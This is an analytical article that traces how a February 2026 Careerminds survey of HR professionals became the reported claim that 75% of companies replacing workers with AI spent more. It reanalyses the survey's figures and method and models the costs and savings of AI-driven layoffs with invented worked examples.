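# The 2026 survey behind the claim that 75% of companies replacing workers with AI faced higher costs

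## What was reported in August 2026 and where the figure came from

In August 2026 news sites reported that 75% of companies that had replaced workers with artificial intelligence (AI) ended up spending more. The figure almost certainly comes from Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), a survey of 600 human resources (HR) professionals who had made layoffs in the previous twelve months. Of these, 30.9% said that refilling the jobs had cost more than cutting them had saved, 42.4% said they had broken even, and 26.7% said they had saved money overall. The 75% figure combines the first two groups, which add up to 73.3%, even though more than half of the companies in them reported breaking even.

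The difference matters because companies usually justify replacing people with AI by the savings on payroll. Other employers would have a strong reason not to try it if three companies in four lost money that way, but the odds look poor but not terrible if fewer than one in three lost money and nearly as many gained.

An *AI-driven layoff* is a job cut that an employer or survey respondent attributes to AI or similar technology. The attribution may be wrong, since a company that is short of money can also name AI as its reason. Careerminds asked about layoffs "due to technological advancements like AI replacing roles and responsibilities", which could include older kinds of automation. It also uses "redundancies", the British word for layoffs. *Rehiring* means filling a role again after cutting it, with the former worker or someone else. A company *breaks even* when its costs equal its savings.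 *Augmentation* is the alternative to replacement, in which workers get AI tools and keep their jobs. Careerminds' example is the travel site Tripadvisor, which gave routine tasks to AI so that its customer support teams could concentrate on cases that need human judgment.

Careerminds mainly sells outplacement, which is career help that employers buy for workers they lay off. In a press release that HCL Review's *1 in 3 Organizations Rehire for More than HALF of AI-Led Layoffs* reproduces, the company advertises one-to-one coaching in more than 80 languages, at lower cost than traditional firms. It also sells Workforce Intelligence, a product that maps the skills of an employer's staff and lets managers model a restructuring before committing to it. An outplacement firm earns money when employers lay people off, so it has no obvious motive to discourage layoffs. But Workforce Intelligence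 should sell better to employers who believe that others have cut the wrong people because they lacked information. Careerminds draws that conclusion at the end of its survey page, just before recommending the product.

### From February to July

Careerminds surveyed the HR professionals on 12–14 February 2026 and published the results on 19 February. Careerminds, not journalists, introduced the 75% error. It appeared in a section heading in those results, "75% of organizations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved", directly above the three-way split that corrects it.

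The company's press release kept the split but changed the heading. According to the same 75%, the layoffs "cost their bottom line". The bottom line is profit, and a company that breaks even on a layoff makes the same profit as it would have without one, so the new phrase, though vaguer, is no more accurate than the old one.

The first trade coverage mostly left out costs. Dexter Tilo (2026), in an article of 12 March that also ran in HCAMag as *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*, opened with the finding that two in three employers were already rehiring. That figure combines the 32.7% who had refilled between a quarter and a half of the roles they cut with the 35.6% who had refilled more than half. The article gives no figure for costs. It also describes employers as "rehiring laid off staff", but Careerminds measured the share of roles refilled, and new people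 may have filled any of them. Careerminds had encouraged this misreading with a heading about rehiring "laid-off employees".

By late March, The HR Digest's *A rehiring crisis has hit some businesses* had correctly reported that nearly one third of respondents had paid more to bring roles back than they had saved by cutting them. People Matters, an HR publication with several regional editions, also ran an early story that gave the survey's rehiring figures to the decimal point and described "instant regret" among HR leaders. People Matters appears again in the chain of reports in August.

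A second round of coverage followed in July, this time including the press release's heading. On 13 July, CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* (2026) repeated most of the press release for accountants, including the "75% of organizations" heading and the split beneath it, so readers could check one against the other. Around the same time, Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *Washington University Olin Launches 3 New Master's Programs Built Around Employer Demand* covered the survey as the second item in a news roundup for business students. It described the companies as "racking up unexpected costs", a weaker and safer claim than saying they made a loss.

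### ZDNET and the August reports

Two later reports cite an article by ZDNET, a technology news site, as their source. *Companies Replaced Workers With AI* (Puri, 2026), published on 21 August by the UK edition of International Business Times, attributes the 75% to "new industry data reported by ZDNET". At about the same time, People Matters' *75% of businesses that replaced staff with AI ended up spending more* credited ZDNET in almost the same terms. People Matters named no survey, sample size or date, and left out the split. It had published figures from the Careerminds survey months before, but nothing in the August story connects it to those figures.

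We can only infer that ZDNET's number came from Careerminds, based on two matching figures. Alongside the 75%, People Matters reported that 90% of the organisations would reverse their decision if they could. Careerminds had reported that nine in ten would approach things differently given the chance. One shared round number could easily be a coincidence, but two about the same narrow group of employers, a few weeks after a fresh round of publicity, are much less likely to be.

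Careerminds compared the savings from layoffs with the cost of rehiring. But People Matters, following ZDNET, did not mention rehiring and explained the extra spending mainly by the cost of running AI, such as monitoring and specialist staff. Perhaps a writer took the headline number and attached a general explanation of why AI projects are expensive, or perhaps ZDNET drew on another survey that happened to produce the same pair of figures. The first seems far likelier. If so, the explanation in the August story did not come from Careerminds, because Careerminds reports no question about what the AI systems cost to run.

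The "nine in ten" figure changed more in the retelling than the 75% did. In Careerminds' results, 41.2% of HR leaders would definitely approach the layoffs differently, 50.3% would make selective changes, for example to which roles they cut, and only 8.4% would do the same again. The press release described the first two groups as people who "regret" the restructuring. Reports in August described them as organisations that would reverse the decision altogether. But the 50.3% would include a manager who wishes she had kept two of the programmers and cut elsewhere, and who doesn't want to undo the layoffs.

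The survey was still circulating on 3 September, when the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), roughly "Over half of the bosses who got carried away with AI layoffs regret it". The article names Careerminds and gives the sample of 600. Its "over half" is the 54.6% of companies that, according to Careerminds, felt the layoffs had not been worth it because the AI needed more human oversight than they had expected. Another headline based on the same survey put the share who regretted the layoffs at nine in ten.

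### Three wordings of one claim

The August coverage contains three similar-sounding versions of the cost claim, each comparing the cost with something different. The summary attached to Puri's article says companies found the replacement "more costly than expected", which compares the cost with a forecast. The article itself says 75% found that the replacement "cost more than it saved", which compares the cost with the savings. People Matters says the companies "spent more money", which compares a company's total spending with what it spent before.

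Three invented companies show how each version can be true while the other two are false. Each company cuts $1 million from its annual payroll. The amounts are for the first year, in thousands of dollars.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll saved | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost the managers expected | 200 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Money paid out for the replacement | 500 | 700 | 600 |
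| Profit lost because customers left | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| New spending on unrelated things | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Cost more than expected? | **Yes** (500 against 200) | No (1,100 against 1,200) | No (600 against 600) |
| Cost more than it saved? | No (500 against 1,000) | **Yes** (1,100 against 1,000) | No (600 against 1,000) |
| Spent more money than before? | No (down 500) | No (down 300) | **Yes** (up 100) |

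Company A budgeted badly but still had a *net saving* of $500,000, which is the payroll it saved minus every cost the replacement caused over the year. Company B's managers expected a bad first year because severance pay and installation come early, and the year was slightly less bad than they had feared. Much of Company B's cost was lost business, which never appears as spending. Company C benefited from the replacement, but its total spending rose because it opened a new warehouse in the same year.

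The second and third versions are equivalent if every cost of the replacement is money paid out and nothing else in the company changes, because spending then rises exactly when the replacement costs more than it saves. Few companies go a year without other changes. The result also depends on the period measured. Company B might be ahead by the end of its second year, but a manager surveyed after six months would have reported a loss.

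The largest group in Careerminds' results is companies that broke even, for example by saving $1 million through job cuts and then spending $1 million to refill the jobs. Such a company's layoffs very probably cost more than it had expected, since few managers lay people off to finish where they started. But the layoffs did not cost more than they saved, and, other things being equal, the company did not spend more than before. So "more costly than expected" is the only one of the three wordings that could plausibly cover all 73.3%. Even that wording has only indirect support, because Careerminds does not report asking what savings the companies had expected. The two stronger wordings fit the 30.9%.

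Careerminds has a partial defence of its heading. It points out that its comparison omits lost productivity, falling morale and the knowledge that leaves with experienced staff. A company that broke even on rehiring but suffered those losses would be worse off overall. That is surely true of some of the 42.4%, but nobody knows how many, because the published results put no money value on the losses. The defence also supports only the wording "cost more than they saved", not "spent more money", since a company can lose morale and knowledge without spending more.

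## What the Careerminds survey asked, found and can show

Careerminds surveyed 600 HR professionals in February 2026. All had made recent layoffs, but only 78.8%, or about 473 people, attributed layoffs at their organisation to technological advancements such as AI. The later questions, including the one about cost, seem to concern only this group. PropertyCasualty360 (2026), an insurance trade news site, mistakenly described all 600 as working for organisations that had laid people off to make way for AI.

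The 78.8% is a share of HR leaders, not of layoffs, but the press release that HCL Review reproduces states that technology drove 79% of recent layoffs. An HR leader whose company cut ten jobs because of AI and 490 because of falling sales could count among the 78.8%, as could one whose company cut all 500 because of AI. The survey therefore gives no estimate of how many jobs AI replaced.

The figure is also high compared with the company's earlier research. Careerminds' *AI redefines layoff decisions, revealing a growing employer-employee gap* (2026) is based on a November 2025 survey of 500 HR leaders at large American organisations. Careerminds' *Workforce resilience in the AI era* reports that 57% of them thought layoffs likely in the next year, and that 47% of that group named increased use of AI as the main factor. The February question was worded more loosely, which probably explains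 part of the gap. Fortune (2026) also reported a lower rate, with 44% of 750 American finance chiefs planning any AI-related cuts, though that is a share of all firms and not only of those making layoffs.

Some respondents may also have blamed AI for cuts that had other causes. Andrea Derler of Visier, which analyses workforce data, called AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs" in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). If many respondents did this, part of the survey's cost result reflects ordinary layoffs that cut too many jobs.

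Careerminds has published very little about its method. The survey page gives the month, the sample size and the requirement that respondents had made layoffs, and the press release adds the exact dates. Neither includes the questionnaire, the number of people who answered each question or the size of their companies. Neither explains how Careerminds found 600 HR leaders in three days, or mentions weighting, which means counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the real mix of companies. The release refers to "U.S. organizations", but the survey page doesn't name the country.

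AAPOR, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, asks researchers to disclose the dates of their survey and the sample size for each list or panel they used. Some HR surveys disclose this and more. CIPD, the British professional body for HR, reported that the pollster YouGov questioned 2,019 senior HR professionals and decision-makers online between 19 September and 14 October 2025 and weighted the answers by business size, sector and industry. The *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026) from Resume Genius, which sells a résumé builder, at least names its partner, the survey platform Pollfish, which questioned 1,000 laid-off workers in a single day.

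Careerminds probably used an online opt-in panel, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. It received 600 responses within three days, including a Saturday, and that speed is typical of such panels. Careerminds could have surveyed its own clients instead, but it would be remarkable for that many HR departments to reply so quickly.

### The results

The first column of this table paraphrases the questions, because only the answers are public.

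| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| How well AI replaced the roles | All roles, with no operational problems: 21.4%. Some roles: 66.1%. The layoffs caused more problems than they solved: 12.3% |
| Share of cut roles refilled | More than half: 35.6%. Between 25% and 50%: 32.7% |
| Time until refilling | Within three months: 17.8%. Within six months: a further 52.1%. Over a year: 2.1% |
| Rehiring costs against savings | Cost more than saved: 30.9%. Broke even: 42.4%. Saved money: 26.7% |
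| Why the layoffs fell short | AI needed more human oversight than expected: 54.6%. Lost critical skills and expertise: 32.9%. Remaining staff couldn't fill the gap: 28.1% |
| Whether they would do the same again | Definitely act differently: 41.2%. Make selective changes: 50.3%. Change nothing: 8.4% |
| Level hit hardest | Entry-level: 31.5%. Mid-level: 15.6% |
| Share of cut roles that could have moved elsewhere in the company | Up to a quarter: 51.3%. Between 26% and 50%: 28.3% |
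| Whether the company formally considered retraining or moving people | No: 55.1% |
| What would have improved the decision | Clearer understanding of AI's capabilities: 53.8%. More data on employees' skills: 40.6%. Testing scenarios first: 33% |

Two-thirds of respondents said AI had successfully replaced some of the roles, and about one in five reported complete success. People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise* presented the two-thirds result as AI replacing some tasks but no entire jobs, which is much gloomier than the published result.

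Careerminds's figure of 54.6% who felt the layoffs "weren't worth it" should be read with caution, because the caption of the accompanying chart describes the answers only as reasons why the layoffs had not lived up to expectations. Respondents could evidently choose several reasons, since the three published shares add up to 115.6%, and satisfied respondents may never have seen the question. A manager could choose "more oversight than expected" and still think the layoffs were worthwhile. Only 12.3% said that the problems outweighed the benefits, which would be hard to explain if more than half thought the layoffs were a mistake.

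Even so, respondents complained far more often about *oversight cost*, the staff time spent checking, correcting and supervising AI output, than about AI tools that underperformed. About 20% reported underperformance, according to the trade press, though the text of the survey page omits this figure.

Careerminds wrote that entry-level roles "bore the brunt" of the cuts, but fewer than a third of respondents named them as the hardest hit, and more than half gave answers that Careerminds didn't publish. In the survey, 55.1% said their company never formally considered retraining or moving people. This is probably one of the more reliable results, because HR departments would normally run such a process and their staff should know whether it took place.

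The rehiring figures are surprisingly high. Even if every company refilled only the lowest share in its band, the average company refilled about 26% of the roles it cut (half the roles at 35.6% of companies, plus a quarter of the roles at 32.7%). Visier's records, which cover 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, show that employers rehire about 5.3% of the people they lay off, as Axios reported. The survey measures refilled roles and Visier measures rehired people, so both figures could be right if companies mostly gave the refilled jobs to new people. Respondents may also have overstated how much they had refilled, or counted ordinary hiring as a reversal.

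### Counting the 75%

Rounding 73.3% up to 75% was a minor fault beside counting companies that broke even as losers. Careerminds printed two of the shares to two decimal places, 42.37% and 26.69%, and this makes it possible to work out roughly how many people answered. The *base*, meaning the group of which a percentage is a share, has to be a number for which whole people produce both decimals. A base of 600 fails, because 254 people would be 42.33% and 255 would be 42.50%. Only two bases up to 600 work:

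| Base | Cost more than saved | Broke even | Saved money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 472 | 146 | 200 | 126 |
| 236 | 73 | 100 | 63 |

The larger base, 472, is much more likely because it is only one short of the 473 people who attributed layoffs to technology, and perhaps one of them skipped the question. This inference would fail if the company had weighted its answers. The base of 236 would make sense if only half the group had received the question, for instance because the rest had not rehired enough people to judge.

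If the 472 were a random sample of companies with AI-driven layoffs, the usual formula would give the sampling error, where *p* is the share and *n* the base:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.309 × 0.691/472) ≈ 0.042

That is about 4 percentage points either way, so the true share of companies that lost money would probably lie between 27% and 35%. With a base of 236, the error would be about 6 points. But the sample was almost certainly not random. AAPOR calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading", as the pollster Langer (2026) reminded the association's annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research*. The 4 points cover only chance variation in who was sampled, and the real uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

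Even that minimum error could explain why more respondents reported a loss than a gain. On the larger base, 146 reported a loss and 126 a gain. If losses and gains were equally common among companies, random samples of this size would still show a gap of at least 20 about a quarter of the time. So the survey can't establish whether AI-driven layoffs lose money more often than they save it.

The survey also counts every respondent equally, regardless of company size. If ten small firms each lost $50,000 on their layoffs and one large firm saved $20 million, the survey would record ten losses and one gain, even though the firms together saved a net $19.5 million.

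### Would nine in ten reverse the decision?

People Matters reported in August that 90% would reverse the decision, a claim with even less support than the 75% figure. None of the published answers was about undoing the layoffs, and the 90% figure seems to come from the 91.5% who said only that they would change something.

The survey's results show that saying one "would change something" has little to do with regret. Of all respondents, 21.4% said AI had replaced the roles completely and without operational problems, but only 8.4% would repeat the process unchanged. Even if all of the 8.4% came from that group, at least 13% of respondents had a smooth replacement and would still change something. By the same reasoning, at least 18.3% saved money and would still change something. Both figures assume that the same people answered all these questions. The CPA Practice Advisor headline includes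 all of these people in the "9 in 10" who regret their layoffs.

The answer that only 8.4% chose was also unusually demanding. Respondents had to agree both that the restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would repeat it without any change. Few managers would say both about any large project. Someone who was delighted with the savings but wished she had given people longer notice couldn't honestly choose that answer.

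Even the 41.2% may include people who would cut the same number of jobs more slowly, or buy different software. The share who wish they had never made the layoffs is unknown, but it should be below 41.2% if the three answers form a scale. The answers do show that few of these HR leaders were happy with how their company had gone about the layoffs.

### What the cost question measured

The comparison Careerminds described, between savings and rehiring costs, leaves out what companies paid for the AI itself, such as licences, installation and oversight. It omits other costs too, but this omission alone provides the best available defence of the 75% headline. If a company's rehiring costs exactly cancelled its savings, any spending on AI would have left it with a net loss. On that reading, all 200 respondents who broke even in the comparison would have lost money overall, and 73.3% would be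 correct.

The defence assumes that AI brought no benefits, such as faster service or extra sales, beyond the payroll savings. It also assumes that respondents left AI spending out when they judged their "savings". Above all, it assumes that they calculated carefully before answering "broke even", and there are good reasons to doubt that.

If a company cuts 100 jobs paying $100,000 each and refills half of them after six months, it saves $5 million over the year on the 50 jobs that stay empty and $2.5 million on the 50 it refills. Rehiring would have to cost $7.5 million, or $150,000 per new hire, to cancel those savings. That is a year and a half's pay, far more than recruiting and training someone for an ordinary job normally costs. The next table gives this break-even cost per hire for other cases, ignoring severance and AI spending.

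| Share of cut jobs refilled | Cost per hire that cancels a year's savings, refilled after 3 months | Refilled after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $325,000 | $350,000 |
| 50% | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| 75% | $58,000 | $83,000 |
| 100% | $25,000 | $50,000 |

A company that refills nearly all the roles it cut within a few months could easily lose money on rehiring alone, but one that refills half or less almost never should. Only 35.6% of respondents had refilled more than half of the roles, while 73.3% reported a loss or no gain. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37.7% of respondents had refilled half or less and still said that rehiring had consumed the savings. Measuring over a shorter period lowers the cost per hire at which that happens, but not by enough to explain these answers. If a company refilled half the jobs after three months and assessed the savings at six,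 each hire would still have to cost $75,000 to consume them.

Many respondents must therefore have been thinking of other costs, such as severance or higher pay for the new staff, or guessing. The three shares add up to 100%, so the published results contain no "don't know" answers. It is very unlikely that all 472 HR professionals knew the net financial result of a restructuring less than a year old. Those who didn't know would naturally choose "broke even", which may account for a large part of the 42.4%.

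Guesses of that kind would make both losses and gains look rarer than they were. Of the 272 respondents who gave a definite answer either way, 54% reported a loss and 46% a gain. That seems a fairer summary of the opinions in the survey than "75%", though it is still based on opinions rather than company accounts.

HR staff usually handle severance and recruitment, while another department tends to pay for the software, so they see some of the relevant costs much more clearly than the rest. Zapier sells automation software, and its *Companies spend six figures on AI* (2026) reported that a third of employees didn't know what their company's AI cost. HR leaders presumably know more than the average employee, but they may still know little about benefits that appear in sales or customer service, which would make them more likely to report a loss.

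Memory could bias the answers in either direction. A hurried search for replacements last month is easier to recall than a smaller payroll since last summer, so respondents may give rehiring too much weight in the comparison. But they also made the layoffs themselves, and some will have preferred to remember them as a success.

### How far the respondents can be trusted

If the company used an opt-in panel, some of the 600 respondents may not have been HR leaders. Pew Research Center describes "bogus respondents" who rush through such surveys to collect the reward, and who cause particularly large errors in questions about rare behaviour. They also appear to claim that they belong to groups researchers are looking for. This survey was open only to HR managers who had recently laid people off, which few people have done.

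Bogus answers can be common in opt-in polls. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested an opt-in sample of 11,114 American adults in November 2024 by asking about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim, including a visit to the International Space Station and the use of an invented social network called Fizzypress. At least one of the four was claimed by 18% of respondents, and 10% said they had been to the space station. Mercer also classed 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated, and noted that subtler ones may have gone undetected. Langer cites a 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which found evidence of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases on several panels, and in 41% on another.

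Nobody outside the company can tell how many such answers the February survey contains. If 18% of the 472 people, or 85, gave bogus answers chosen at random, about 28 would fall into each of the three groups. Removing them would lower the share that lost money only from 30.9% to 30.5%, because the published split is already close to thirds.

However, Mercer notes that inattentive people tend to pick answers near the top of the list. If all 85 had picked "cost more than saved" because it came first, only 16% of genuine respondents would have picked it. If all 85 had picked "saved money" because that came first, 38% of genuine respondents would have picked "cost more than saved". The company hasn't published the order of the answers. Bogus respondents also tend to say yes to whatever they are asked, which would inflate the 78.8% who blamed technology if this was a yes-or-no question.

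These are risks, and panel companies do screen their members, but a client often has to take the screening on trust. Langer gives the example of the Bible Society, a British charity that commissioned surveys from YouGov. The surveys appeared to show a religious revival among young people. YouGov had not properly applied some of its checks, and it later found fraudulent respondents in the data. The charity said it had no access to the systems meant to catch them.

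The sponsor had a commercial interest in the results. On 24 February, five days after publishing the survey, Careerminds (2026) launched its planning software, Workforce Intelligence, with an announcement that cited two of the survey's results. The software offers two of the improvements that respondents endorsed: more data on employees' skills and the ability to test scenarios first. If the company wrote the answer options with its product in mind, it would have found demand for the product almost regardless of what respondents thought.

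The announcement also described the 35.6% that had refilled more than half of the roles as a share of all companies that had made layoffs, while the press release gave it as a share of only those with AI-led layoffs. The press release is probably right, because 168 of 472 people is 35.6% and no whole number out of 600 gives that figure.

Careerminds' interest in the results most likely affected which questions it asked and how it described the answers, including the 75% heading. That would tilt the survey towards findings of regret and bad planning. There is no sign that the company altered the numbers. It published the shares that saved money (26.7%) and broke even (42.4%), which a sponsor determined to mislead could have left out.

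### Compared with what, and after how long?

The 30.9% rate of losses is hard to interpret without knowing how often other layoffs lose money. The software company Orgvue calculates that layoffs in general cost firms $1.27 for every $1 they save, once severance, unemployment insurance and similar costs are included, according to Axios. If that is typical, it might be a fairly good result that more than a quarter of the layoffs in the survey saved money and only three in ten lost it. But the Orgvue figure covers more costs than the February question did, so the two can't be compared directly.

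About 127 of Careerminds' 600 respondents had made layoffs but did not attribute them to technology, so they could have served as a comparison group. If Careerminds had asked them the same cost question, it could have reported whether AI-driven layoffs turned out worse than the rest. The sampling error for a group of 127 would be about 8 points, small enough to detect a large difference. Without that comparison, readers will naturally blame AI for all the losses, including those that any hasty round of job cuts would have caused.

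The survey also covered a short period, the previous twelve months, so the layoffs were on average perhaps six months old. Many of the costs come early, so this timing exaggerates losses. It also causes an error in the opposite direction, because a company that cut jobs in January had barely had time to discover that it needed the people back.

The survey covered only layoffs from the past year, so no company could have waited more than a year to refill one of those jobs. The press release is therefore wrong to treat the low share of companies that reported waiting that long, 2.1%, as a sign of how quickly they noticed the skill gaps. The people who gave that answer, about ten of them, must have been thinking of earlier layoffs or not reading carefully. The finding that most rehiring happened within six months has a similar weakness, since about half of the layoffs were probably less than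 six months old and any rehiring after those had to happen within six months.

These companies cut jobs between February 2025 and February 2026, relying on the AI systems available at the time. The systems on sale at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable, so a company replacing the same jobs today would probably need less oversight for each task and have fewer roles to refill. The survey therefore likely overstates the failures such a company should expect. But better AI doesn't help a company that cuts jobs without finding out what the work involves, and 53.8% of respondents said a clearer understanding of what AI could do would have led to better-informed decisions.

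## What a company saves and pays when AI replaces a worker

Five kinds of cost reduce the net saving when a company replaces a worker with AI. For one role, over a stated period:

Net saving = payroll saved − severance − AI fees and integration − oversight − lost quality and knowledge − rehiring

The company saves the worker's pay, benefits and payroll taxes for as long as the role stays empty. Severance is a single payment at the start, and its size depends on the contract, the country and the worker's years of service. The other items are harder to predict, and some appear only months after the layoff.

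### What the costs amount to

Integration means connecting an AI system to a company's data and adapting it to the work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* explains that this can cost enough to make a workable system unprofitable. Integration also takes specialists. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) reported in June that AI-related roles pay up to three or four times what the average worker earns, so a company that cuts four ordinary jobs and hires one such specialist may save nothing. Gartner also warned that unbudgeted workforce costs can exceed the cost of the technology.

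Oversight takes time because people who use generative AI move from producing work to evaluating it, often with little context, as *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes. Checking a report is much quicker than writing one if the checker knows the subject, but the company may have laid off the person who knew it best.

Some of this cost falls on colleagues who never chose to use AI. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford use the word "workslop" for AI output that looks finished but is no use to the person who receives it. In their survey, 41% of workers had received some, and each instance took nearly two hours to fix. CERIAS's *Invoice Enclosed* (2026), a blog post from Purdue University's information security centre, cites their estimate that workslop costs $186 a month for each worker who receives it. If 41 people in an office of 100 receive it, that comes to about $91,500 a year,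 more than the cost of one $80,000 job. A manager adding up what AI costs could easily miss this amount because no vendor bills for it.

Lost quality and knowledge are the hardest costs to estimate. Johnson (2026), in *Will Companies Pay Later for Today’s AI-Driven Layoffs?*, argues that AI handles the routine cases and leaves the difficult ones, such as fraud disputes and billing irregularities. The senior staff who could resolve them often leave in the same round of cuts. Customers may then leave, but few companies could tell how many left for that reason.

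Johnson puts the cost of replacing an employee at 50% to 200% of annual salary, compared with about $874 for retraining one. Much of that research predates the spread of AI at work, and he expects replacing an employee to cost more now because new hires need to know both the job and the AI tools. Figures near the top of the range probably include the output a company loses while a new person learns.

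Former workers may also ask for more money. SHL, which sells tests for assessing staff, polled more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Britain. Of those whom AI had replaced, 51% would want a substantial pay rise before going back, according to Tilo (2026), in *AI rebounding will cost more*. Survey respondents have no reason to ask for little, so employers may be able to rehire them for less. But any pay rise would add to a company's costs every year, unlike a one-time recruiting fee.

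### Bills that grow with use

Companies increasingly pay for AI by the token, a unit of text about four characters long, instead of paying a flat fee. Token bills are harder to forecast than salaries because they depend on how heavily staff and software use the system.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, according to Angelo (2026), *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. It had encouraged staff to use AI with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by how much they used it. Andrew Macdonald, the chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect the rising use with more useful features for customers. About 95% of Uber's engineers were using such tools, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*.

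Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, as it confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). An employee can therefore spend up to $18,000 a year on one tool or $36,000 on two. Orosa's *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over* reported that heavy users had been spending about $2,000 a month.

The overrun is less alarming than it sounds. Orosa gives the number of engineers as roughly 5,000 and Uber's research and development spending in 2025 as $3.4 billion. If every engineer reached the limit on one tool, the bill would be $90 million a year, or 2.6% of that spending. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, also found the overrun unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding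 agents would become. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision.)

Uber was also augmenting engineers with AI tools, not replacing them, so its bill is weak evidence on whether replacing workers saves money. It does show how badly a company can underestimate its usage. A company that uses up a year's budget in four months is spending at three times the planned rate. If it had used the planned rate to justify job cuts, the extra spending would reduce the saving.

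Other bills have grown even faster. *'You just hired a million bad employees'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an unnamed AI firm told the bank UBS its spending on Anthropic's models had risen from $20,000 in December to about $1 million in July. The firm was adding alerts and limits but did not want its staff to stop using AI.

The most quoted comparison with wages comes from Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* that his team spends far more on computing than on employees. But his team does research on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and needs far more computing than a customer service department would.

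### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company cuts some roles that each cost $80,000 a year. For each role, it pays $15,000 in severance and $30,000 a year for AI with oversight. After six months it refills some of the roles, spending $25,000 on recruitment and training for each. It keeps paying for AI on those roles until the end of the year, perhaps because it signed an annual contract. The example leaves out lost quality and knowledge.

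| First year, per role | Role stays empty | Role refilled after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll saved | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Severance | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| AI and oversight | −$30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Rehiring | $0 | −$25,000 |
| Net saving | $35,000 | −$30,000 |

If *r* is the share of roles refilled, the company breaks even when

35,000 × (1 − *r*) − 30,000 × *r* = 0

which gives *r* = 35/65, or about 54%. If it refills 60%, it loses an average of $4,000 on every role it cut.

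If the $30,000 for AI and oversight is left out, the same company, with 60% of its roles refilled, appears to be $26,000 ahead on each. Careerminds' question compared savings only with rehiring costs, so this company's HR leader could honestly have answered that the layoffs saved money. A company that refilled every role would appear to break even, although it had lost $30,000 on each one. Asking only about rehiring costs can therefore lead to badly understated losses, but an invented example can't show how often that happened among the survey's respondents.

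The break-even point depends a lot on the cost of rehiring. At $40,000 per hire, half of the $80,000 and near the bottom of Johnson's range, the company breaks even with only 44% of roles refilled.

Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers AI replaced, often at a higher cost. (In June it wrote "up to 30%".) Even if this forecast comes true, most AI-driven layoffs could still save money, though news reports present it as a warning about expensive mistakes. If the company in the example refilled 30% of the roles it cut, it would still be $15,500 ahead per role cut.

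### The second year

In the second year the company pays no severance and hires nobody. If it also drops the AI for the roles it has refilled, those roles cost what they did before the layoffs, and each empty role saves $50,000. With 60% refilled, the company saves an average of $20,000 per role cut, which turns the first-year loss of $4,000 into a two-year gain of $16,000. If costs and savings accrue evenly, the company recovers its first-year loss during the third month of the second year.

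| When the company works out the result | Net saving so far, per role cut |
|---|---|
| After six months, just before rehiring | $10,000 |
| After six months, just after rehiring | −$5,000 |
| End of the first year | −$4,000 |
| End of the second year | $16,000 |

An HR leader surveyed roughly six months after the layoffs could report a gain one week and a loss the next. The company never recovers the $30,000 it lost on each refilled role, and all of the later gain comes from the 40% of roles that stay empty.

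The gain can also shrink or disappear. If the company keeps paying for AI on the refilled roles but gets no extra work from it, the company is still $2,000 behind per role after two years. If it drops the AI but has to pay the returning workers 20% more, the two-year gain shrinks from $16,000 to $1,600.

Some costs may also appear only over a longer period. Gartner (2026) warned in September that workforce cuts may bring short-term gains but deplete the supply of junior staff who later fill senior posts. A company that stops training juniors may not notice the shortage for several years, and by then the cost won't look like a result of the layoffs.

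### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies "so-so" when they displace workers but barely raise productivity. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024) gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone systems as examples.

Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect lowers demand because machines do work people used to do. The productivity effect raises it because output becomes cheaper, so companies can sell more and need people for the remaining tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) expresses the change in wages as the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. So-so automation displaces as much labour as other automation, but hardly any productivity gain offsets the loss.

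So-so automation can still be profitable. If AI and oversight cost $75,000 a year in the example instead of $30,000, leaving the role empty would save the company $5,000 a year once the severance was paid off, though the worker would still have lost the whole job. If the AI bill then came in 10% over budget, the company would lose $2,500 a year instead. Companies that automate for a small expected gain are therefore the most likely to end up losing money, and the heavy oversight that Careerminds' respondents complained of is the kind of cost that would wipe out such a gain.

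It is not yet clear whether generative AI as a whole is a so-so technology. According to *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the early evidence looks more like displacement than offsetting growth. The paper also cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found widespread chatbot use but little measurable effect on earnings.

### When automating a task pays

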